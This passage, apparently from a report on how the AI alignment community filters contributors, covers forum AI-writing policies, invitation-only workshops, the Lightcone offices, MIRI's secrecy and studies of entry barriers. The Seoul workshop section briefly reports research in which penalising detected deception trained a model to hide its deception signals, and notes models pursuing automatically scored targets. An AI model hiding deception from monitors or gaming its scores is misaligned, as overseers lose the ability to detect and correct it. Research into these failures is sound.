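Since 2025 the moderators have also faced an influx of essays written with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots. An LLM can produce a presentable essay in seconds, but a moderator has to read some of it to find out whether it has any substance. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, barred first-time authors from using any AI-written text. It asked established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes for a post of 1,000 words, to vouch for everything in the result, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

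In the discussion of that policy, a moderator reported that the site received four or five LLM-written posts a day, or roughly 1,500 to 1,800 a year. The team's policy posts give no overall rejection rate, though anyone could count the entries in the moderation log. Moderators tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user and relied on style to spot AI text, which was already becoming harder to do.

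Judging posts by style also causes false rejections. A non-native English speaker who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, a standard English test, said they used an LLM to check grammar and technical terms, but that the ideas in their posts were entirely their own. They could not guarantee that their posts would never look like AI writing, and thought the policy used language to filter out good ideas from other cultures. A moderator replied that such authors were at worst in the same position as before LLMs existed. The moderators had no time to investigate who had a good reason for using an LLM, and many readers gave up on AI prose whatever its origin. The moderators refused exceptions for disabilities on similar grounds. Another non-native speaker on the site disagreed with the objection and suggested risking a few errors or asking a friend to read the draft.

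The team revised the rules in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They admitted that the old policy had amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which moderators had enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Authors must now put any text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited in labelled blocks. They don't have to label text that an LLM only lightly edited, or disclose using one for research. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold, which the team has lowered. These automatic rejections now apply to established users too, which removes some of their advantage over newcomers. A newcomer's post that is mostly labelled AI text is still unlikely to be approved.

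The moderators' main justification is that readers treat a post as testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes and to be able to ask why, and an author who let an LLM choose the words may not have an answer. Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, objected that he often dictated a draft, had an LLM tidy it up and then edited the result. As he read the rules, he would have to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written, and readers would take the label as a sign that the posts were skippable. The moderators told him that his posts were fine and that the software had detected no AI writing in them. Habryka offered to let authors in Nanda's position ask for permission before publishing. But Habryka did not trust people to judge their own case, and said that high-karma users also got it wrong too often.

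Another critic argued that the rules would drive away people who were using AI to automate alignment research. The critic thought good results should be enough, without researchers also having to persuade readers to look past the label. In reply, a moderator pointed to the list of rejected posts and asked whether the site would be better with unmarked text like that. The list is good evidence about typical submissions, but the critic was worried about the rare valuable one, which a moderator with a few minutes per author could easily miss.

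### The EA Forum follows

The EA Forum, which had long been more relaxed than LessWrong about what it published, adopted LessWrong's automatic rate limits in the summer of 2025. Sarah Cheng of the forum's team explained in a note (*All of Sarah Cheng 🔸's Comments + Replies*) that new users were posting a lot of low-quality AI-generated material, and that she hoped the limits would keep it from crowding out better posts. The forum had also begun to let moderators move weak posts by new users off its front page, where almost everything had previously appeared. Some members worried that this would discourage newcomers and make the forum less friendly.

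A user called Jason feared that a committed group could use strong downvotes to silence people with unpopular views. He suggested that the software restrict someone only if about two thirds of the votes on their work were negative, and that users with little karma have a quick appeal to a human moderator who did not presume the software was right. Cheng promised to consider this once the team had more data on the limits' effects.

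The two sites' policies on AI writing have diverged. The EA Forum at first asked authors to disclose their use of LLMs, but some disclosed far too much and others far too little. In July 2026 it started to label posts automatically based on a detection program's score, and it lets readers decide what to do with the information. One member wanted it to ban wholly AI-generated posts instead, arguing that they take longer to read than to write, and that when there are many of them, readers are less likely to notice a good idea from a newcomer.

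## How do invitation-only workshops, chat channels and reading groups work?

Workshops, shared offices and private chat channels leave much less of a public record than LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which keep nearly everything people post there public. People who fail to get into these private venues may never learn whether anyone considered them.

### Who gets into an alignment workshop

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs one of the main series, the Alignment Workshop. The first, in San Francisco in February 2023, had 80 machine learning researchers, according to *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*. FAR.AI's *News* page lists more than 150 attendees in Singapore in April 2025, more than 300 in San Diego that December and more than 200 in London in March 2026. Three hundred people is over a quarter of McAleese's estimate of the whole AI safety workforce in 2025,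 though the workshops also draw academics and policy experts from outside that workforce. FAR.AI also holds much smaller meetings, such as one in San Francisco in February 2026 where roughly 25 researchers discussed how to detect deception by AI systems.

All these events are invitation-only, but anyone can ask for an invitation through FAR.AI's *Events Expression of Interest Form*. Applicants give their position and organisation (or write "Independent"), summarise their experience, and list the questions they hope to make progress on. FAR.AI would much prefer a link to a Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's publications and citations. That suits a professor who has never worked on alignment better than an independent researcher whose best work is on LessWrong. FAR.AI reviews the forms but warns applicants not to expect a response, which leaves them in the same position as early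 applicants to the Alignment Forum.

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (Lim, 2026) is an account of the London workshop by a newcomer who did get in. Lim had moved from physics and industry into AI safety through the ERA fellowship, a research programme in Cambridge. Lim puts the fellowship's acceptance rate below 1% and estimates that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop. Lim knew of about four who were invited, so the 15% figure probably rests on fewer than 30 applications. If these estimates are about right, FAR.AI turned away most of the fellows who applied, even though they had already passed a much harsher selection.

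Lim thought the selectivity helped people talk, because everyone had met some standard, so strangers trusted each other and senior researchers were willing to spend time with a beginner. Two people independently recommended the same researcher to Lim, and that researcher gave detailed feedback on Lim's project, as if reviewing a paper. Another attendee suggested a possible collaboration over coffee. The fellows whom FAR.AI did not invite would presumably have benefited from the same introductions.

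Organisers use the word "invite-only" loosely. FAR.AI also applied it to a workshop for academics in September 2026, yet *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* (2026) invited interested people to apply, with applications reviewed as they came in. At the Vienna workshop in July 2024, restrictions on entry varied over the course of the event. According to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), 129 people attended the workshop itself, around 250 came to an "Open Social" afterwards, and nearly 100 came to an informal follow-up the next day.

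Other organisers take open applications and choose among them. Ammann (2024) announced ILIAD, a five-day conference for more than 100 researchers on the scientific foundations of alignment, with a public application deadline. AISUM25 had room for about 50 people. Its organisers said they selected applicants because demand exceeded the space and they planned little introductory material. They gave beginners a list of resources instead. These events may be just as selective as FAR.AI's, but a stranger can find out when and how to apply.

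MIRI used workshops to find people it did not already know. Its workshops on AI risk for computer scientists required no familiarity with its research, according to MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*, and people unsure whether they would fit in could email to ask. In a fundraising post, MIRI suggested the workshops to programmers as a way to get to know the organisation. The organisers could judge people by several days of conversation, which gives an unknown programmer a better chance than a list of publications would but takes far more of the organisers' time per person.

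### What participants may repeat, and what organisers publish

The Seoul Alignment Workshop, on 6 July 2026, was off the record by default. FAR.AI's rules in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) covered every conversation at the venue and every message on the event's online platforms. Journalists wearing press badges could move about freely, but they could report a conversation only if the participant explicitly agreed, and a talk only if the speaker had chosen to go on the record. Only organisers and registered press could write about the event for news outlets or professional media. People who broke the rules risked removal and restrictions on attending future events, a serious penalty for a researcher who depends on such invitations.

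Some workshops use a looser arrangement, the Chatham House Rule. Participants at the Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* (2026) could discuss the ideas elsewhere but not say who had expressed them. The institute charged for admission and selected participants "to keep the content specific and focused". Outsiders can learn what people argued at such an event, but not whether an argument came from a leading expert or someone with a stake in the matter.

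Three weeks after the Seoul workshop, which nearly 200 people attended, FAR.AI published a long account of it, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026: What We Learned*, and posted recorded talks on YouTube. The account names the speakers and includes some frank remarks. For example, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT admitted that he and the AI safety field had been slow to take seriously the problem that models learn to pursue whatever a computer can score automatically, at the expense of what people want.

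Much of the research was already public. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented work on training a model to avoid deception by penalising it whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its internal workings. Increasing the penalty mostly trained the model to hide those signs. The paper had received an honourable mention at ICML, a large machine learning conference held alongside the workshop, so outsiders could read it.

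Confidentiality in Seoul therefore hid little of the research and mostly protected what people said to each other between talks. FAR.AI's account includes each speaker's conclusions and the disagreements among panellists but no questions from the audience, so readers can't tell what objections other experts raised. On the Alignment Forum, those objections would appear in the comments.

Lim's account of London shows some of what a reader misses. Lim asked many attendees why researchers who study the inside of a model usually look at its activations (the values it computes for a particular input) rather than its weights (the numbers fixed during training). Some strongly preferred activations. Others saw drawbacks in both and asked Lim what the research was trying to find out, which proved more useful than a direct answer. Lim names none of them, so a reader who wanted to pursue the question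 would have to start again.

### The Lightcone offices

A shared office can offer its members conversations like those at a one- or two-day workshop, but all year. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, opened one in Berkeley in August 2021. More than 100 people eventually had more or less permanent access, and 500 to 600 used the offices at some point, including guests and partygoers. Three organisations, including FAR.AI, had their main office there. Lightcone spent about $110,000 a month on rent, food and contractors.

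Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, it published messages that Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace had written on the offices' private Slack. Pace wrote that they had invited people whose work on reducing the risk of human extinction they respected, and people in good standing in the effective altruism movement. They kept out people who had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault, and people they thought would put many others off, for instance by lacking basic social skills.

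Over the last year, Pace had chosen people mainly by their standing. One sign of standing was major funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy or from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 and turned out to be a fraud. Checking who funds a person is much quicker than checking whether their research is good. But gatekeepers who rely on funders also copy their mistakes, and Pace thought the offices were filling with people who had done no great work that he knew of.

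Habryka had felt strong social pressure to keep out "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", had given in, and now thought this was probably a terrible mistake. He feared that the offices had created a social hierarchy with little basis in anything he cared about, and even he had become anxious about being left out of some important inner circle. His admission is unusual evidence, because rejected people can seldom prove that a gatekeeper judged them on manners instead of merit.

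Poor selection was only part of the reason for closing the offices. After the fall of FTX, Habryka was no longer confident that helping the AI safety community grow did more good than harm. He believed that its ideas and members had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably sped up the development of the technology they feared. Pace complained that members had put little effort into helping one another develop, and he thought that few new projects had come out of the offices except among people who already had a long history together. But when he interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other people about the closure, he learned of several benefits the offices had provided.

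Habryka also reported that many people in alignment found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that some said they had better ideas after moving away. He did not know whether their work supported this. MIRI's researchers, however, had said that closed retreats helped them think more freely. Both reports may be accurate, because keeping strangers out makes it easier to speak freely, but less so if the people who remain can influence a participant's grants, jobs and future invitations.

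Lightcone designed its next venue, Lighthaven, differently from its offices. Lighthaven charges for most things, which Habryka's team thinks has made relationships less sycophantic. It mainly hosts conferences and other programmes, and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. Lightcone describes it as "a lot more curated, and a lot less insular" than the offices, because the small resident group shares it with large events for neighbouring communities. People whom Lightcone would not choose as residents can still meet the residents at conferences.

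### Listed and unlisted chat channels

Most online discussion groups are easier to join. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Communities* (2026), a directory on AISafety.com last updated on 30 March 2026, lists dozens of local and online groups and marks only a few as invitation-only. The table gives examples of both kinds.

| Group | Platform | Who it is for | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact Community | Slack | Participants and facilitators of BlueDot's AI safety courses; invitation only | Very active |
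| Cyborgism | Discord | People working on combining humans with AI systems to speed up alignment research; invitation only | Active |
| Alignment Ecosystem Slack | Slack | People building up the AI safety field; invitation only | Inactive |
| AI Safety Discussion | Facebook | Mainly people with machine learning experience or knowledge of AI safety | Semi-active |
| AI Safety Discussion (Open) | Facebook | Anyone | Semi-active |
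| EleutherAI | Discord | Anyone interested in open-source AI research, with a strong focus on alignment | Very active |

The invitation-only groups differ in how outsiders can join. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, admits people to its Slack through its courses. The entry for the Alignment Ecosystem Slack includes an email address for anyone who thinks they belong there, while the Cyborgism entry gives no way to request an invitation.

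The two Facebook groups cover the same subject, but one is mainly for people who already know something about it. Experts can avoid beginners' questions there, while beginners can ask them in the other group. The directory lists both groups as semi-active, so the filter has not made the specialist group noticeably busier, but this rough scale does not measure the quality of discussion.

EleutherAI does its research as a grassroots collective with an open Discord server, so serious technical work does not always need a closed channel. People in open communities can also be invited to closed events. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, for example, spoke at the Seoul workshop about her work on removing dangerous knowledge from the data used to train openly available models.

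The directory began as a shared document that volunteers maintained and anyone could add to. plex, who co-wrote its announcement, was delighted when people the team didn't know started adding entries. The volunteers also added a note about whom to contact for one invitation-only Slack. A list compiled this way includes a private channel only if somebody who knows about it wants strangers to find it. A research team has no reason to advertise its internal Slack, and a group that recruits through friends would only get requests it had to refuse if it advertised. People who hear of such a group may also hesitate to mention it, because they don't know how public its existence is.

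Other channels exist for a single purpose and a fixed set of people. The Lightcone offices' Slack had one for debating the offices' closure. Outsiders heard about it because Habryka and Pace copied some of its messages to LessWrong. Habryka first wrote one of these messages in October 2022, five months before the offices closed. It lists many criticisms of the field, including that much alignment research looked suspiciously like research on making AI more capable. Reading it would have helped anyone deciding that winter whether to enter the field. Nobody knows how many conversations like this never leave their channels, so the directory can't be used to estimate how much of the field's discussion is private.

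### Reading groups and selective courses

The AISafety.com Reading Group meets every fortnight to discuss a paper or essay on AI safety. It organises its meetings through Alignment Ecosystem Development's Discord server, and anyone can join. Many local groups in the directory offer something similar. The Frankfurt group is open to everyone, and the Finnish Center for Safe AI runs a weekly reading club.

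In a selective course, an organiser chooses the participants and gives them access to a private network. People who take a BlueDot course can join its Slack, where they meet other participants and the facilitators who lead the discussions. Applicants whom BlueDot turns down can still find many of the field's main texts online, but they miss the chance to meet people who have just studied the same material and to hear about projects and jobs through this network.

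Courses can select people without relying on reputation. *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* describes a part-time research programme with a two-stage application. Applicants first submit a CV and estimate how likely they are to have ten hours a week free. They then answer 15 timed multiple-choice questions on their chosen subject, such as probability and decision theory for people interested in the theory of agents. The organisers guaranteed personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, and had received 168 applications when they wrote. A test like this lets unknown applicants show what they know, but it can't identify someone who has an original idea and gaps in their education.

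Lim puts the ERA fellowship's acceptance rate at under 1%. This gives some idea of the competition for places, but acceptance rates are a poor guide to standards. A programme that advertises widely will reject a larger share of its applicants than one that only insiders know about, even if the second has higher standards.

Organisers of selective programmes can also share recordings of the teaching with people they did not admit. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School chooses its students by application and expects them to understand current machine learning. According to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026), recordings from previous years are available in an archive. FAR.AI released recordings of its New Orleans workshop so that researchers who could not attend could see the talks.

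### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

The spaces described so far keep conversations private but usually allow the research to be made public. Under its 2018 policy, MIRI also kept most of its research private, releasing a result only when it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI feared speeding up dangerous AI, and it also wanted to avoid spending time explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders. Nate Soares, then its executive director, thought few people gained much from such explanations. He often met readers of MIRI's papers who had badly misunderstood why it was doing the work.

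Soares compared MIRI's notes with the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday. Most scientists did not need to read the journals, because James Clerk Maxwell later condensed Faraday's discoveries into a few equations. But Maxwell, who was not Faraday's colleague, worked from what Faraday had published, so the example also supports releasing rough work in case someone outside the group can make sense of it.

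MIRI expected the policy to have several drawbacks. It would have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers, get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and no longer be able to speed up other people's work by sharing insights as they arose. Donors would have less evidence of whether it deserved support. The longer it held back a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone was to waste effort rediscovering it. MIRI hoped to offset some of the harm to recruitment but expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. It still thought the policy would make its own research considerably faster.

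Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called MIRI's decision the most extreme response it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work, and noted that AI researchers routinely post papers online for anyone to read. On LessWrong, *On MIRI's new research directions* described the decision as sensible because it would help MIRI to concentrate.

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. One reason was that progress had been too slow. The project had tried to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without the gradient-descent methods that train today's neural networks. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different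 experiments.

This does not show that secrecy was to blame, because the problem was extremely hard and there is no open version of the project to compare it with. But the expected speed-up was not enough, and outsiders could do little to find out what had gone wrong. Soares was not sure whether the fault lay in the theory, MIRI's execution, or the difficulty of the subject. An expert in another field might have been able to tell if they had seen the work. Anyone who now tries a similar approach risks repeating the same mistakes, and failures are especially likely to stay unpublished under a policy that requires a specific reason for release.

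MIRI did publish some research during this period. Its favourites from 2020 were Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. But MIRI warned that its public output was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", so outsiders could not judge the organisation's work even by reading everything it published. Students who hoped to join could not study most of MIRI's work or get its attention by improving on it.

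The feared loss of donations did not happen in 2020. MIRI received more than $6 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. A new organisation without MIRI's reputation could hardly expect to raise that much for research that few people could see.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, withholds some research but has published its internal policy for handling information that could be dangerous if it spread. It wanted to encourage accountability, and wrote that it should be ashamed if it broke its own principle. It also accepted that secrecy can hurt productivity, so it hoped shared rules would help organisations work together. Outsiders can read what standards Conjecture has promised to apply, although they can't see what it withholds.

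### The private conversations MIRI published

In the autumn of 2021 MIRI set up several private Discord channels, where Yudkowsky, Soares and others debated researchers who disagreed with them, including Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah. The main subjects were how hard alignment is and how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be. MIRI then published the logs on its own blog and on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. MIRI (2021) described them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The editors fixed typos, reordered some messages for clarity and removed the names of people who did not want to appear, but cut nothing of substance.

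The first log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, shows where two experts disagree. Ngo was more optimistic partly because he expected AI systems to do most of the alignment work eventually. Yudkowsky answered that such systems would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, which he thought even more dangerous than having them engineer microscopic machines. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, Ngo recognised this as a crux, a point that could change his mind, and asked what made those abilities so dangerous. If the two had written separate essays, readers might have had to work out for themselves which of many disagreements mattered.

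Publication also created problems the participants did not have in private. Yudkowsky had come with guesses about what was holding Ngo back, while Ngo had come with questions, so some of Yudkowsky's replies looked evasive on the page. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to describe any of his arguments as his main one, because he chose what to emphasise according to the person he was talking to. Those choices could mislead readers who started from different assumptions.

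Yudkowsky was still cautious in the closed channel. He believed that somebody would have to use advanced AI for a drastic act that stopped everyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world. His example was melting all GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He explained that this was a stand-in for another idea, also politically unacceptable, and that it let him reassure anyone who was shocked that he did not actually plan to do it. He did not name the real idea in that exchange.

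People outside the channels could respond only after publication, but some of the debate then continued in public. In December 2021, Holden Karnofsky posted a reply to Yudkowsky's criticism of a method for forecasting advanced AI, and LessWrong hosted an open discussion after the last log. MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 talking to other researchers and writing up its views, and later judged that this had helped people understand its position. In its early 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it expected. MIRI (2025) listed its work on AI governance and a book for the general public as its recent achievements when writing to donors.

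## Do entry barriers improve discussion?

Closed workshops and private channels leave too little public record for anyone to measure the quality of their discussions. The AI Alignment Forum publishes its discussions, so their quality is easier to study, but much of the existing evidence is opinion. The researchers its developers consulted before launch wanted a filtered site. In its FAQ, the forum promises "even higher standards of content quality than LessWrong". An administrator wrote in 2021 that comments on LessWrong were generally worse than those on the Alignment Forum, though still among the best on the internet.

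### Selection and effect

All of these people could be right even if the barrier improved nothing. Members and administrators choose which LessWrong posts appear on the forum. If they choose with any skill, the forum's average post will be better than LessWrong's, though not as good as the average in a collection of each year's ten best LessWrong posts. Selection alone can produce this difference, without the barrier changing what anyone wrote.

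An entry barrier improves discussion only if it changes what people contribute. For example, a busy expert might answer comments on an invitation-only forum but ignore them on an open site, or an author might check an argument more carefully because members will read it. Selection alone saves readers time, but a list of recommended posts could do this without restricting who may write. A barrier can also do harm by discouraging people from writing, and the average quality of the posts that do appear doesn't reflect this loss.

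Someone involved in the forum's design predicted in 2021 that opening it to everyone would bring in many more weak posts and, especially, weak comments. This person admitted the prediction could be wrong, because the comments on LessWrong were pretty good. They still favored starting with a barrier, even if it later proved unnecessary, because the forum could open at any time, but closing it after quality fell would mean turning away people who already took part. This is a sensible argument for caution, but it doesn't show whether barriers improve discussion.

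To measure the effect of an entry barrier, researchers would have to compare a forum's discussion with what the same people would have written without the barrier. They can approximate this by studying how discussion changes when a site changes its entry rules. Administrators could also choose at random which borderline submissions to promote, then compare the replies to those promoted and those not.

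### Counting alignment research

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) counted the field's output in *Understanding AI alignment research*. By March 2022 they had collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, about 28,000 from LessWrong and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before formal publication. That is about 13 LessWrong posts for every forum post, but LessWrong is much older and covers many other subjects, so the ratio is not a rejection rate. The team used LessWrong only as a baseline and concentrated on the forum and arXiv.

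On both sites the yearly number of articles had grown quickly since 2017. Most authors had written fewer than five, while six had written more than 60 each. The five most prolific authors on the conceptual foundations of alignment had written 444 of the 988 articles in that group (45%, or slightly less if they co-wrote any with each other). This pattern might arise because members can post freely while everyone else has to wait for promotion, or because the field is young and a few people are unusually keen, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

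Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so the quality of work in the two venues is hard to compare. An essay on how to define an agent and an experiment on a language model have different kinds of flaws, and citation counts would favour whichever subject has more academics working on it.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a program to recognise alignment research from a paper's title and abstract. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment researchers had only cited, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. It reliably rejected articles on quantum physics and accepted posts from the forum. However, the program sorts papers by subject, so a muddled alignment paper could score as well as a brilliant one.

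The program did uncover a problem in the team's own data. The number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to drop dramatically after 2019 while the forum kept growing. The team had started from a list of papers compiled in 2020 and suspected that its later additions had missed many. Running the program on arXiv's main AI section turned up 4,621 more papers, and with these included, the number of arXiv papers grew as fast as the forum. Any comparison between venues can go wrong in the same way, because the result depends on who decided what to include.

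More recent surveys also mainly catalogue what exists. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) drew on every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post, and organised about 800 links. Its writers spent roughly two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of them, so the review describes the field more than it assesses quality. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of papers, and its creator was still working out how to add forum posts.

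*Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Many researchers evidently found the forum useful, perhaps because of its filter or perhaps because their colleagues used it.

### A worked example

Even a barrier that only selects can stop working well when circumstances change. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 of every 100 submissions are good, and that moderators approve 80% of the good ones and 10% of the weak ones. They publish 24 good posts and 7 weak ones, so 77% of published posts are good.

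Now suppose the subject becomes fashionable and 1,000 posts arrive, 60 of them good. The moderators judge as well as before, and they publish 48 good posts and 94 weak ones. Readers get twice as many good posts, but these are harder to find because they make up only 34% of what is published.

The odds that a published post is good equal the odds that a submitted post is good, multiplied by how many times more likely the moderators are to approve a good post than a weak one. In this example, they are eight times as likely. Before the influx, the odds are 30 to 70 for submitted posts and therefore 24 to 7 for published ones. Afterwards, they are 60 to 940 for submitted posts and 48 to 94 for published ones.

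To get back to 77% while still approving 80% of good posts, the moderators could approve only about 1.5% of weak ones. They would need to become much better at telling good posts from weak ones while reading ten times as many. If their judgment stays the same, they can only apply a stricter standard, which also excludes more good posts.

How many more depends on how the moderators' impressions vary. Suppose they score each post, the scores of good and weak posts follow bell curves of equal width, and they publish everything above a fixed cutoff. Approval rates of 80% for good posts and 10% for weak ones then imply that good posts score about 2.1 standard deviations higher on average. To restore the 77% share, the moderators must raise the cutoff until only 37% of good posts and 0.7% of weak ones pass. The table compares the cases, with post counts rounded to whole numbers.

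| Situation | Good posts approved | Weak posts approved | Published: good / weak | Share good | Good posts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 submissions, 30 good | 80% | 10% | 24 / 7 | 77% | 6 |
| 1,000 submissions, 60 good | 80% | 10% | 48 / 94 | 34% | 12 |
| The same 1,000, with much better judgment | 80% | 1.5% | 48 / 14 | 77% | 12 |
| The same 1,000, with a higher bar | 37% | 0.7% | 22 / 7 | 77% | 38 |

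With the higher bar, the moderators reject 38 of the 60 good posts. They publish fewer good posts than before the influx, although people submitted twice as many. A regular reader who looks at everything would notice no change, but someone who arrives through a search engine looking for a particular idea is less likely to find it.

LessWrong's moderators faced a choice of this kind in 2023 and raised their standards. The example shows why regular readers can be happy with a filter that has become much harsher on newcomers. The moderators may still have been right, because a site on which two thirds of posts are weak may lose the readers who make it worth writing for.

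### Wikis that began requiring accounts

The moderators in the example can only judge what people submit, but real barriers also discourage people from submitting anything. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) measured this effect on 136 wikis, websites that their readers write and edit together. The company Wikia hosted these wikis, many of which covered popular culture such as games and television shows. Each had let people edit without an account and then suddenly began to require one.

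Hill and Shaw compared each wiki in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for whether it was already growing or shrinking. They counted an edit as bad if another editor undid it completely, and as good if nobody did. As a stricter test of quality, they measured how much added text survived later edits. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki.

| Per week | Before | After | Change |
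|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Good edits | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting text (words, weighted by how many later edits they survived) | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

By these estimates, the share of good edits rose from 93% to 98%, but the wiki lost 208 good edits a week to prevent 34 bad ones, or about six good edits for every bad one. An administrator who looked only at the remaining edits would have missed this loss and thought the rule a success. Hill and Shaw found it hard to imagine how such results could support requiring accounts, because undoing damage on a wiki is usually much easier than writing something new.

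Even people who already had accounts contributed less. Their good edits fell by about 37%, although the new rule required nothing new of them and they had less vandalism to clean up. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that outsiders' edits, including poor ones, prompt regular contributors to come back and improve a page, but they had no data on how this worked in individual cases. If they are right, a barrier can reduce contributions from the people inside it as well as from those it keeps out.

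The estimates are averages, and results varied a good deal between wikis. Good edits fell on 86 wikis but rose on 50. The rise in new accounts is the least reliable result, because it came mostly from a few large wikis, and new accounts fell on more wikis than they rose on. The administrators had agreed to the change, and many had asked for it, so its timing was not random. Hill and Shaw found no sign that this had distorted the results, but they do not claim that wikis that stayed open would have responded the same way.

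Their finding agrees with an experiment that *Value of IP Editing* describes. Wikipedia readers who started to edit saw an optional request to register first. This tripled new registrations compared with asking afterwards, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished their edits. When the page made it clearer that they could continue without registering, productivity fell by 15%.

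Entry barriers involve different trade-offs on a research forum than on a wiki. Nearly all the edits on these wikis were good, so almost any obstacle was bound to stop more good edits than bad ones. LessWrong's moderators, however, have been receiving a large number of submissions, most of which they consider weak. Undoing vandalism on a wiki takes a click, while a plausible but confused essay can take up half an hour of a specialist's time. A registration form might deter someone correcting a comma, but it is unlikely to deter someone who has spent a week on an essay.

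Comments are more like wiki edits. A specialist who follows a link to the Alignment Forum and spots a mistake may want to write two sentences and have no other reason to stay. In 2021, visitors who were not logged in saw a comment box under each post. If they submitted a comment and then logged in to an account without membership, the box and their text disappeared. An administrator called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it. Nobody knows how many corrections the forum lost this way. Even without the fault, visitors without membership had to find out that they needed to comment on a different website.

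The wikis had also been open before they began requiring accounts. Hill and Shaw suggest that groups that require accounts from the start may develop differently. The Alignment Forum has restricted posting since its launch, so its members never had to adjust to losing contributions from strangers. Most of them can still get that stimulus on LessWrong, where strangers comment on the same posts.

Applying Hill and Shaw's percentages to the worked example shows what deterrence does, although a research forum would have percentages of its own. If an obstacle kept out 34% of the 60 good posts and 77% of the 940 weak ones, about 40 good and 216 weak posts would arrive. Moderators applying their original standards would publish 32 good posts and 22 weak ones, raising the good share from 34% to 59%. They could reach the same share without the obstacle by applying stricter standards to all 1,000 submissions,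 and would then publish about 34 good posts. Readers would notice little difference between the two methods, but with deterrence the moderators would read 256 posts instead of 1,000, which is a strong reason for a small team to prefer it. However, people who never submit leave no record, so nobody can check whether the team was right to lose them.

Researchers could do a similar study of the Alignment Forum, which opened its submission queue in August 2021, by comparing who posted, who replied and how long discussions lasted in the months before and after. The forum had few posts, so small effects would be hard to detect.

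### Review before publication at Wikipedia

Unlike an account requirement, which treats everyone alike, a reviewer can try to approve only the good work. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) studies Articles for Creation, a Wikipedia process in which newcomers write drafts and an experienced volunteer decides whether to publish them. The process was partly meant to protect newcomers, because anyone who published an article directly risked having it deleted within half an hour, sometimes while still writing it.

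Newcomers began using the review process much more in 2011. That same year, the number of articles per newcomer that stayed in the encyclopedia for at least 30 days clearly dropped. But the drop came in February, and drafts rose sharply only around the middle of the year, so something other than the review process may have caused at least the first part of the decline.

Schneider and colleagues found that reviewers were mostly faster than they had expected. Volunteers reviewed 65.5% of submitted drafts within a day, and only 11% of drafts waited more than a week. More drafts were lost before review, since 29.4% of newcomers' drafts that were at least a year old had never reached a reviewer. Many newcomers asked the help desk whether they had submitted their article or where it had gone, which suggests that some of these drafts failed because the process was confusing.

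The other problem was that hardly anyone else could see the drafts, because Google did not index them and encyclopedia articles did not link to them. In each of the first four weeks, articles published directly attracted more collaborators and more revisions by other people. Drafts had more text changed by others in the first week, but after that the published articles were ahead on this measure too. Wikipedia normally improves a poor article by letting many people work on it, but under review one person accepted or rejected each draft. Draft writers then had to fix the problems alone, although they knew the least about Wikipedia's rules.

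Schneider and colleagues also took part in the process and saw that reviewers had more to fear from accepting a bad article than from rejecting a good one. Other editors could see a bad article and complain to whoever had accepted it, while a rejected draft went back to its author, who was usually new and had no standing to object. Reviewers on a research forum are in a similar position, because every member can see a weak post they approve, but few will look for a good one they reject.

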